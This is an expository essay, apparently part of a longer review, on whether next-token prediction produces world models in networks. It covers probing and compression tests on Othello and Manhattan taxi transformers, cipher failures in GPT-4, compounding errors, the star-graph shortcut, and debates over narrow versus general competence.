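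A belief state over three hidden states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one process that Shai and colleagues used, the belief states an ideal observer would pass through form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map to only 20 per cent of the inputs and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting method alone hadn't produced it.

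Another process prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the two match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues compared how well the belief states and the next-token probabilities explained the distances between the network's activations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the belief states scored 0.95 and the next-token probabilities 0.31. The whole pattern appeared only when they combined all the layers.

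So even training a network to predict one token at a time can lead it to represent more than the next token requires. But the evidence comes from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A network has far too few activations to give every possible situation in English its own probability, and nobody knows what a language model keeps and what it drops. Shai and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations or find out how the network updates its belief states, so their result is about how the network represents states and leaves open whether it models the transitions between them.

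### A taxi driver without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that the usual tests can be badly misleading. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 would still suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

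They propose two stricter tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Both tests follow the continuations for many steps, because two states may differ only in what is possible much later.

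Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained from scratch on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination from real taxi records, followed by computer-generated directions such as "north" and "east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. For new pairs of places, it almost always produced a valid route, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the transformer's activations 91 per cent of the time.

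On these measures, the network appears to have learned the map, but it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression, and its recall in the distinction test was 0.20. Vafa and colleagues then sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one to force a detour. The share of valid routes fell from 99 to about 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour, and to 8 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent.

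The network was trained only on shortest routes, so a detour left it partway along a route unlike any in its training data. It apparently represented its position well enough for a probe to find, but couldn't reliably use that position to choose the next turn. A transition model, which represents where each turn leads, would have let it recover from the detour, as a driver who knows the streets can.

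Another network, trained on 91 million random walks through the city, handled detours much better. When each turn had a 50 per cent chance of a random detour, 97 per cent of its routes were still valid. Yet it scored only 0.50 on compression, and the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets that ran over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

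The compression score is strict. A single continuation that the network allows after one sequence but not the other counts as a complete failure, so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the map is wrong. The score also depends on how small a probability counts as ruling out a turn. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method without thresholds because of this sensitivity. The detour results are easier to interpret and measure something closer to what people would want from directions.

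### Othello again, and some planets

Vafa and colleagues also tested both versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction, and nearly all its games stayed legal after forced changes to its moves. These results confirm Li and colleagues' conclusion. They are also the best evidence that the network has something like a transition model, because the tests look many moves ahead. The championship version scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when Vafa and colleagues changed one move in ten at random.

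The networks compare as follows. All of them learned from scratch, and none has read any ordinary text:

| Training data | Number of games or routes | Probe accuracy | Compression score | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Othello games | 20 million | 98% | 0.98 | 97% |
| Championship Othello games | About 112,000 | 91% | 0.00 | 5% |
| Shortest taxi routes | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
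| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks through Manhattan | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Probe accuracy is above 90 per cent in every row, so it barely separates the networks that cope with detours from those that don't. More training data did not always help, since the network trained on 31 million routes did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million. The two successful networks were both trained on random behaviour, one on random play and the other on random walks. Such data reaches odd situations by many different paths, so a network can predict it well only by keeping track of the current position.

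In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues tested how well a network's knowledge carries over to a new task. They trained the network further on small artificial data sets and looked at how it extended them to new cases. A network that has learned the rules of its world should extend them in ways that fit those rules. In the best-known experiment, they trained a transformer from scratch on simulated planetary orbits, and it became very good at predicting where the planets would go. They then trained it to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The forces the network predicted did not follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a different, nonsensical one for each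 sample of solar systems.

The result is evidence against Sutskever's remark that predicting a token well means understanding the reality behind it. It is less surprising given that log loss rewards only continuing the orbit accurately, which can be done without any idea of force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in 1609, nearly eighty years before Newton published his law of gravitation.

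### Why a network represents some things it does not need

Othello-GPT represents squares that have no effect on the next move, which is puzzling if training rewards only better predictions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to how transformers learn. A feature can help predict the next token directly. It can also help predict later tokens, because the network can use activations from earlier positions, so training rewards computing useful ones in advance. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps on move 30 will also run on move 12, even if it doesn't help there.

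Rofin and colleagues trained their own small Othello network and measured how much each of these influences contributed. Together, the influences strongly pushed the network to represent squares that affect the legal moves. For the remaining squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the other influences still had some effect. Accordingly, the probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately, and the gap grew in the deeper layers.

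This reconciles much of the Othello evidence. Othello-GPT represents the whole board, as Li and colleagues found, but it represents the parts that matter for the next move more robustly. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that the model has trouble telling apart boards with the same legal moves.

In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained small networks on children's stories and prevented some of them from preparing for later tokens. The average loss was 2.53 for the normal networks and 3.29 for the restricted ones. Probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features worked about equally well in both. So the networks seem to learn grammar from predicting the next word directly, while keeping a story coherent requires information that becomes useful only later.

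### Evidence from large language models

Large language models are harder to test because nobody can write down the true state of the world that a web page describes. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by using a logic puzzle about three people in three seats. If A is in seat 1, then "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3" produce the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures this consistency. None of the eight models tested scored above 0.53.

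These scores are weak evidence that the models had no coherent picture of the seats. The test gave a model five further statements, and one inconsistent judgement meant failure. Suppose a model has a coherent picture but gets 10 per cent of its judgements wrong at random. It will judge a given statement inconsistently 18 per cent of the time, and will pass all five only 37 per cent of the time. The taxi map study checked for random errors, but this one did not. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and most or all of them were post-trained.

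Researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large post-trained model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). This method replaces parts of the network with more interpretable features and follows how they influence one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". As with Othello-GPT, changing an intermediate fact changed the output to match.

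In their best-known example, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and when they added features for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The model had evidently selected the last word first and then written a line leading to it, one token at a time.

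This is planning in a modest sense, and the plan is about the model's own sentence more than the rabbit in it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may be unusually clear. Rofin and colleagues found something different in the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, where the features that mattered most for later tokens were, if anything, less useful for predicting several tokens ahead. They conclude that such look-ahead comes mainly from an overlap between what helps predict the next token and what helps predict later ones, and not from planning. Both results can be true, because a rhyme is a rare case where a writer has to choose a later word early, and Claude is also a larger model with a different training history.

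### Local rules and world models

Critics often say that networks learn a collection of local rules, or heuristics, rather than a world model. In Othello, one such rule might be to flip the disc on B4 if a player has just moved to A4, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites work from 2024 showing that Othello-GPT's model of the board is fragmented.

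But the rules of Othello can also be written in this form. A capture depends on the square of the new disc, the direction, and the number of discs trapped, which gives 960 possible rules. A network that applied all of them correctly would contain all the information about how captures work. Similarly, a street map amounts to 9,846 local facts about which intersection leads to which, and it would be odd to deny that someone who knew them all had a model of the city.

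A network's rules can depend on the current state or on the route that led to it. "From this intersection, you can go north" depends only on the state. "After east, east, north on the way to the station, turn north" depends on the route so far, so it doesn't help someone who arrived by another street. The more a network's rules depend on the state, the better it handles unfamiliar histories. To form a world model, the rules must also cover all the states and agree with one another. A network can meet each of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, so there is a scale from a collection of local rules to a world model. The championship Othello network is near the local-rules end, the random-games network is near the world-model end, and the random-walk taxi network is somewhere between.

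In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) reaches a similar position from the philosophy of science. He describes a language model as a very large number of probabilistic laws, each linking a particular context to what comes next. He thinks these laws capture causal structure because training on varied text reveals which differences in the context matter, much as an experimenter learns by changing one condition at a time. The taxi results support his emphasis on variety. Shortest routes lack that variety because they never show what happens after a wrong turn.

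The orbits are harder to place on the scale. A long enough list of rules for continuing orbits could be complete and consistent, and depend only on the planets' positions and speeds, yet still not give the force. Newton's law is valuable partly because people can use it to answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the observations. A network can therefore have a good world model for one purpose and a poor one for another, which is roughly what we would expect on the restricted-domain view.

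Ordinary text resembles the championship games more than the random ones, which is worrying for language models. People write with a purpose, and they leave out most of what everyone knows and most of what nobody would do. But text also covers the same facts in far more ways than 112,000 games cover Othello, and it includes mistakes, arguments and corrections. We should expect language models to form good internal models of whatever people describe in many different ways, and patchier ones of whatever they describe in only a few.

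## Weaknesses that come from training on prediction

Language models may form patchy internal models simply because their training text is patchy, in which case more varied text should help. Some critics make the stronger claim that training on next-token prediction causes failures that more text and larger networks won't fix. The best way to test this is to change only the objective and keep the data and network the same. Few experiments do this, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the objective, the data or the size of the model.

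### Sensitivity to probability

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reason about language models much as biologists reason about animals. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. Similarly, a system trained to predict web text should be best at producing probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

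McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the shift or message. They told GPT-4 the shift and showed it an example. It decoded 82 per cent of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. Textbooks often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences correctly with each of these three shifts, and fewer than 3 per cent with any of the other 22.

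They then kept the shift at 13 and varied the message. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary news sentences but only 13 per cent of jumbled words. Its mistakes tended to make the message more plausible. For example, it wrote "own" instead of "owl" when the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

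The difference between shifts comes mostly from the data, since any learner does better at what it has practised. Training on plenty of examples of a shift of 2 would presumably remove it. Similarly, GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order (80 per cent) than into reverse alphabetical order (32 per cent), which web pages mention far less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in either direction, and web pages mention both directions with similar frequency.

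The effect of the message is more closely related to the objective. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose the model is fairly good at the cipher but not certain of it, so the coded letters alone make "owl" 20 times as likely as "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as common as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The model should then favour "own" by 50 to 1. Human readers do something similar when they overlook a misprint. If the model were certain of the cipher, P(input | output) would be zero for "own", and it wouldn't matter how common the word was.

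This explanation implies that the effect should shrink as models get better at a task, and later evidence fits. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reward to reason before answering. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable messages to 47 per cent for the least probable. It scored almost perfectly on acronyms made from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms, which are rarer. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order, as GPT-4 had.

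McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not impossible. All the models they tested were post-trained, and no experiment compared them with a model trained on the same text with a different objective. The o1 results are two years old, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still illustrates the effect with GPT-4's figures, so the size of the effect in today's leading models may be quite different.

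In principle, any predictor, old or new, will lean towards probable answers when it is unsure how to do a task. This tendency disappears as the uncertainty does, so it isn't a permanent limit. It also lends some support to the restricted-domain view, because McCoy and colleagues used what is rare on the web to predict where GPT-4 would fail. But the boundary they found falls between a cipher with a shift of 2 and one with a shift of 3, rather than between subjects.

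### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, argues that systems that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long texts. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and one wrong token spoils the text, then a text of n tokens is right with probability:

P(text is right) = (1 − e)^n

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) works this out for e = 0.01 and n = 100, which gives 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The figure falls to 13 per cent at 200 tokens and to about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 tokens.

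The arithmetic is right, but it depends on every token being equally likely to be wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, and that grammar and context make the others almost certain. Concentrating the errors doesn't by itself make a text more likely to be right. If 10 tokens in 100 each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the rest are certain, the average error rate is still 1 per cent, and the text is right only 35 per cent of the time. The chance improves if key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. With 20 of them in 1,000 tokens, the text is right 12 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 23,000 if every token had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

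LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on repetitive tasks with a single correct answer. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fell faster than the formula predicts, because earlier steps made later errors more likely. For these tasks, the formula overestimates accuracy on long outputs. One possible reason is that models train only on correct text, so their own mistakes put them in unfamiliar situations. Researchers call this exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that the expected number of errors might grow only in proportion to the length, or in the worst case with its square. With e = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the expected number of wrong tokens could be anywhere from 1 to 100.

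The most doubtful assumption is that errors can't be repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption in its theory of long outputs, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that a model cannot roll back an early mistake. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and it can write ten times as much with the same chance of success. That chance still decays exponentially with length, but the decay may not matter at the lengths people need.

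It is less clear how often models correct themselves. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes self-correction as routine. But *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found real changes of plan in only about 5 per cent of solutions to a set of mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, though the count may have missed smaller corrections. Solutions with a change of plan were usually less accurate than the others. That doesn't show that the changes did harm, since a model has more reason to change plan on a hard problem.

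Recent achievements are hard to reconcile with a high rate of fatal errors per token. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of ruining the solution, success over several thousand tokens would be practically impossible.

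Errors compound in any long process without checks, including a long calculation that a person does by hand. In a language model, they compound as it generates text, and the training objective is at most part of the cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a program around the model could look for errors and go back to an earlier step. LeCun's argument therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on predictors, but it explains why a low error rate and good checking matter so much.

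### What the long-range theorem proves

The December 2025 theorem on recurrent networks gives a more general reason to doubt that long texts must become incoherent. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* considers tests that take the beginning of a genuine document, followed by k more tokens, and classify those tokens as written by a person or a model. One such test might check whether a sum is correct. If it flags 12 per cent of the model's continuations and 2 per cent of the genuine ones, its advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.1.

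For the network in the theorem, no test below a chosen size has an average advantage greater than a chosen value ε across all positions in the text. The network must be larger for longer stretches and stricter tests, but its size doesn't depend on the length of the whole document.

The proof turns any successful test into a way of improving the model. If a test has an advantage of a, making the continuations it flags less probable lowers the average loss by at least a²/4k per token. A somewhat larger network could contain the test and apply this correction. So if enlarging the network no longer lowers the loss by that much, no such test exists, even though training doesn't require anyone to specify the test.

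The assumptions are demanding:

- The theorem covers recurrent networks, not transformers.
- Training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. Real training may not get there.
- The bound on computing time grows at least exponentially with k, so the theorem doesn't promise a practical system for long stretches.
- Every stretch follows genuine text. The theorem doesn't say what happens after the model has written thousands of tokens of its own, unless k is large enough to include them.

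The required reduction in loss is also tiny. For an advantage of 0.1 over 100 tokens, it is 0.01/400, or 0.000025 per token in natural logarithms. A model could therefore fail an obvious test of coherence even though its average loss was almost as low as possible. The same difficulty arises with predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel.

Even a model that satisfied the theorem would reproduce the errors in its training text. But the theorem contradicts the claim that a model trained with a next-token objective can learn only the next token.

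### A shortcut on star-shaped graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main experiment tests whether training minimizes the loss well enough. They argue that LeCun's formula relies on too strong an assumption, that the model already predicts each token accurately when given the correct text so far. On some tasks, training may never produce such a model.

Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. For example, a graph might have these two paths:

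- 7 → 3 → 12 → 20
- 7 → 9 → 5 → 14

The network receives the connections in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (14). It has to write "7, 9, 5, 14". The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 5 leads to 14, only 9 leads to 5, and only 7 leads to 9.

During training, the network sees the correct path up to each point. After "7, 9", it can predict 5 by finding the connection that starts with 9. After "7, 9, 5", it can find 14 in the same way. It can make both predictions without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

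Only the choice of 9 over 3 requires planning. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that once the network has learned the cheat, this is the only token left from which it can learn the search. The network must chain several backward steps together, and it gets no credit for getting most of them right. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, it would have to find the one correct combination out of 100,000 with no signal that it was getting closer.

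When the trained network generates a path by itself, it isn't given the 9. It picks a path at random and follows it correctly, usually to the wrong end. The failure happens at the first choice, not through small errors adding up.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They tried transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, and both did no better than guessing. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) later confirmed the failure. The following results are for a pretrained GPT-2 Large. The number of points in a path includes the centre:

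| Graph | Guessing | Standard training | Path written backwards | Correct path hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Writing the path backwards makes every step a simple lookup, so next-token prediction works well. For the results in the last column, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the usual order but replaced the correct path in the input with meaningless tokens, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph. Without the cheat, it learned the later points first and worked back towards the start. But this training is much harder. It failed on the largest graphs, and nearly always failed with networks that started from random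 weights.

These comparisons come closest to changing only the objective, and they show that the network can solve the task. Training it on only the first choice also failed, which supports the explanation that the cheat uses up the information in the rest of the path.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a less drastic remedy. The network still reads the correct text so far, but it also has to predict tokens further ahead. When it chooses between 3 and 9, it might also have to predict 5 and 14. It can find 5 by taking one step back from the goal, so learning the first part of the backward search now reduces the training loss. According to *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025), earlier versions add an extra transformer block for each additional token.

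The results of multi-token prediction depend on the version used. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, even when it looked four tokens ahead. A network that learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved the task perfectly. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports success on several graphs with a version that inserts extra tokens into the text during training.

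These scores need careful comparison. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some researchers create new graphs throughout training, while others reuse the same 200,000, which is harder. The paper's remedy is to train the network to predict its next internal state, on the theory that this helps it retain all the information that matters later.

Masked diffusion models also learn to predict missing tokens, but they can fill them in out of order, so they don't have to commit to the first token first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) asked left-to-right models and masked diffusion models to give an answer before the reasoning that leads to it. The left-to-right models became much less accurate. The diffusion models lost much less accuracy because they filled in the easier tokens of the reasoning first. This suggests that the problem comes from the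 order of prediction rather than from prediction itself.

### How far the star-graph result reaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects stories. In their example, a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to be a double agent. A model that has read about the betrayal can predict the explanation fairly easily, so it may never learn that the author had to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal. It would then write arbitrary twists and make up explanations for them afterward. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test very large models and don't know whether the failure affects ordinary text.

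Some evidence suggests that next-token models can learn to plan ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyming word before it wrote the line of verse. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes probes that could predict two or three tokens ahead from the activations of GPT-J, an earlier model with 6 billion weights. Unlike the star graphs, ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of the same problem, so a model can learn to plan on the easy versions first.

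A model can also get around the difficulty by writing out intermediate steps. A network that has learned the cheat can follow any path to its end, so it could write out every path and then choose the one that reaches the goal. A program around the model could also try each path and check where it ends, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no such program could recover a plan the model never learned seems too strong for this task. Training on worked solutions teaches models to write out such steps, and Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse how later training by reward can improve on prediction alone.

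The star-graph failure is therefore a weakness of one way of training predictors, and of these cases it is the clearest one where the training method is at fault. It doesn't limit all predictors, because a perfect next-token predictor would give 9 a probability of 1. But it undermines the premise in Sutskever's argument that actual training gets close enough to the lowest loss, because the networks had 200,000 examples of an easy problem and enough capacity to solve it, and were still guessing after standard training.

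## Narrow and general competence, and whether text is a restricted domain

On the restricted-domain view, a predictor's competence drops beyond some boundary. It dropped on the cipher, the taxi routes and the star graphs, but in each case the inputs and outputs were the kind of tokens the networks had trained on, so a boundary around text can't explain those failures. To test the view, we need to define the domain, which people do in at least three ways.

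### Three ways to draw a domain

A domain can be a channel, meaning the form of a system's inputs and outputs. It can also be a subject, such as chess or medicine, or the set of cases that resemble the training data, whatever their form or subject.

For a chess engine, these boundaries nearly coincide. It accepts only chess positions, it can do nothing but play chess, and if it learned from examples, they were all chess games. People who call it narrow seldom have to say which boundary they mean. The boundaries come apart for a language model, and also for Evo2, a family of models that learned mainly by predicting the next letter of DNA:

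| | Channel | Subject | Similar to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Positions and moves | Chess | Games like those it learned from, if it learned from games |
| Evo2 | Strings of DNA letters | Genomes | Sequences with patterns common in DNA |
| Language model | Text | Almost anything people write about | Whatever people describe often and in varied ways |

If "domain" means the channel a model uses for input and output, then text is a restricted domain. A system that takes in and puts out only text can't catch a ball or smell that milk has gone off. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives driving as an example, saying that language models have absorbed every book about it and still can't drive. But text can describe a rash or a football match, and a program can turn a picture into text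 by writing out the colour of every pixel. Being confined to text therefore limits what a model can sense and do far more than it limits the subjects it can deal with.

If "domain" means subject matter, the restricted-domain view is close to false, because text covers nearly every subject. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes the abilities that the company's models gained as their loss fell, and says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 learned tasks from a few examples, GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations, and GPT-4 made good use of written-out reasoning. None of these abilities is limited to a particular subject.

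Similarity to the training data is the boundary that best fits the experiments. GPT-4 could decode a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2, and the taxi network got lost when a detour took it off the shortest routes. But this boundary divides every subject into problems that resemble the training data and problems that don't. The restricted-domain view also requires a boundary that can be described in advance, which is hard here because companies seldom publish their training data and can move the boundary by adding whatever was missing. People's competence is similarly limited by their experience, so someone who learned to drive in Florida may do badly on ice.

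### The next token as a domain

The narrowest possible domain is the training task itself, which is giving probabilities for the next token in a text. Even small models beat people at this in 2022 tests by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, which measured correct first guesses and perplexity. The comparison is a little unfair, since people read for meaning and have no reason to learn that "tickled" splits into "tick" and "led".

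On this reading, the restricted-domain view is easy to defend but uninformative. Even the smallest GPT-2 would count as a superhuman intelligence within its domain. The domain also has no useful boundary, since almost any question can be written as text whose next token is the answer, such as "17 × 24 =". A person with no practice at predicting tokens may answer such a question better than the model.

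### In-context learning from DNA

In-context learning makes it harder to say which domain a system is restricted to, because a model can learn a task from its prompt that its developers never considered. Researchers have often attributed this ability to features of human language, such as sentences with parallel structure. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, looked for it in Evo2, a model trained on DNA sequences.

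Breslow and colleagues wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another. One rule moves every bit one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front, so 01010000 becomes 00101000. For Evo2, they replaced 0 and 1 with two DNA letters chosen at random. With A for 0 and C for 1, this example is ACACAAAAAACACAAA, and a third letter separates it from the next example. After 1 to 128 examples, the model received a new string and had to write all eight letters of the answer correctly. They gave the same kind of problem, written in random digits, to base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which were trained on text.

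Accuracy in both families rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the versions of Evo2 with 7 billion and 40 billion weights were right more than 40 per cent of the time, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 was right nearly 35 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right once in 256 tries. A program that always gave the most common answer in the examples did better than Evo2 when there was only one example. But it didn't improve with more examples, and all the models eventually overtook it, so they must have learned something about how the answer depends on the input.

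However, they learned slowly. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so 128 examples cover half of the possible inputs. A person would probably spot many of these rules after three or four examples.

Evo2's lead over Qwen3 may not mean much. On the simplest rule, copying the string unchanged, the largest Evo2 scored 62.5 per cent and Qwen3 12.5 per cent. Each rule had only eight trials at each number of examples, so these scores represent five successes and one. Qwen3 copies strings easily when the examples are in a familiar format with arrows and line breaks, and its scores jumped whenever the prompt used actual 0s and 1s. Breslow and colleagues therefore claim only that in-context learning exists in Evo2.

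Evo2's weaknesses reflect its training data. On one two-step rule that ends by shifting the bits to the right, it scored 50 per cent and Qwen3 scored 100. Adding or removing a single letter in a gene shifts everything after it, which can ruin the protein, so surviving genomes contain few such changes. Breslow and colleagues suggest this as a reason for Evo2's low score. The frequent repeats in DNA might also help it with copying. Breslow and colleagues accept that genomes and human language could share whatever properties encourage in-context learning.

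Evo2 learned rules unrelated to genomes from examples in its input, even though its channel is about as narrow as a chess engine's and its subject ought to be genomes. No number of examples in its input will get a chess engine to do anything except play chess. Subject matter is therefore a poor guide to what a large predictor can learn, even when the predictor was never trained on natural language.

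### What makes competence general

General competence requires more than breadth, though breadth is its most obvious sign. A phone can do arithmetic, find a route and play chess because it has a separate program for each. Nobody would expect it to handle a task for which it has no program.

A general system should also transfer its skills, so that they still work under distribution shift, when cases differ from those in the training data. It should be able to learn a new task from a few examples and retain what it learns. A practised cook has all of these abilities to some degree, and can make many dishes, work in an unfamiliar kitchen, learn a recipe by watching someone make it once, and still know it the next year.

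Language models have exceptionally broad abilities and can learn from a few examples in context, but they transfer skills unevenly and retain little of what they learn in use.

### LeCun, Hassabis and No Free Lunch

Some researchers think even people don't have general intelligence. LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept makes "absolutely no sense", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gives the example of chess, which he says people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

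Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in what it learns. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also found people's invention of chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, more remarkable than their imperfect play.

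Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues replied in February 2026 that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

They support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search methods. According to a similar theorem for learning, no method is better than any other on unseen cases if every possible problem counts equally.

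The DNA experiment shows why. Each of the 256 possible strings could lead to any of 256 answers, so there are 256^256 possible rules. Suppose all of them are equally likely, and a learner has seen 128 examples. Among the rules that fit those examples, equal numbers give each of the 256 answers for a new string. The examples therefore don't help predict the answer, and any method or person would be right once in 256 times on average.

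Evo2 did about a hundred times better than that because Breslow and colleagues used simple rules, which are a minute share of the 256^256 possible rules. The world outside the laboratory also has many fairly simple regularities. The theorem rules out a learner that is best at every imaginable task, but not one that does well wherever there is a regularity to find. The theorem also doesn't undermine Legg and Hutter's measure, as Goldfeder and colleagues suggest it does, because that measure gives simpler environments more weight instead of counting all environments equally.

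Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system which spreads limited energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none left for each. This assumes that every task has to be learned separately, but someone who learns arithmetic once can use it in accounting, cooking and physics. The argument is more convincing as a practical warning that a specialized system will often do better at its speciality than a general system with the same resources.

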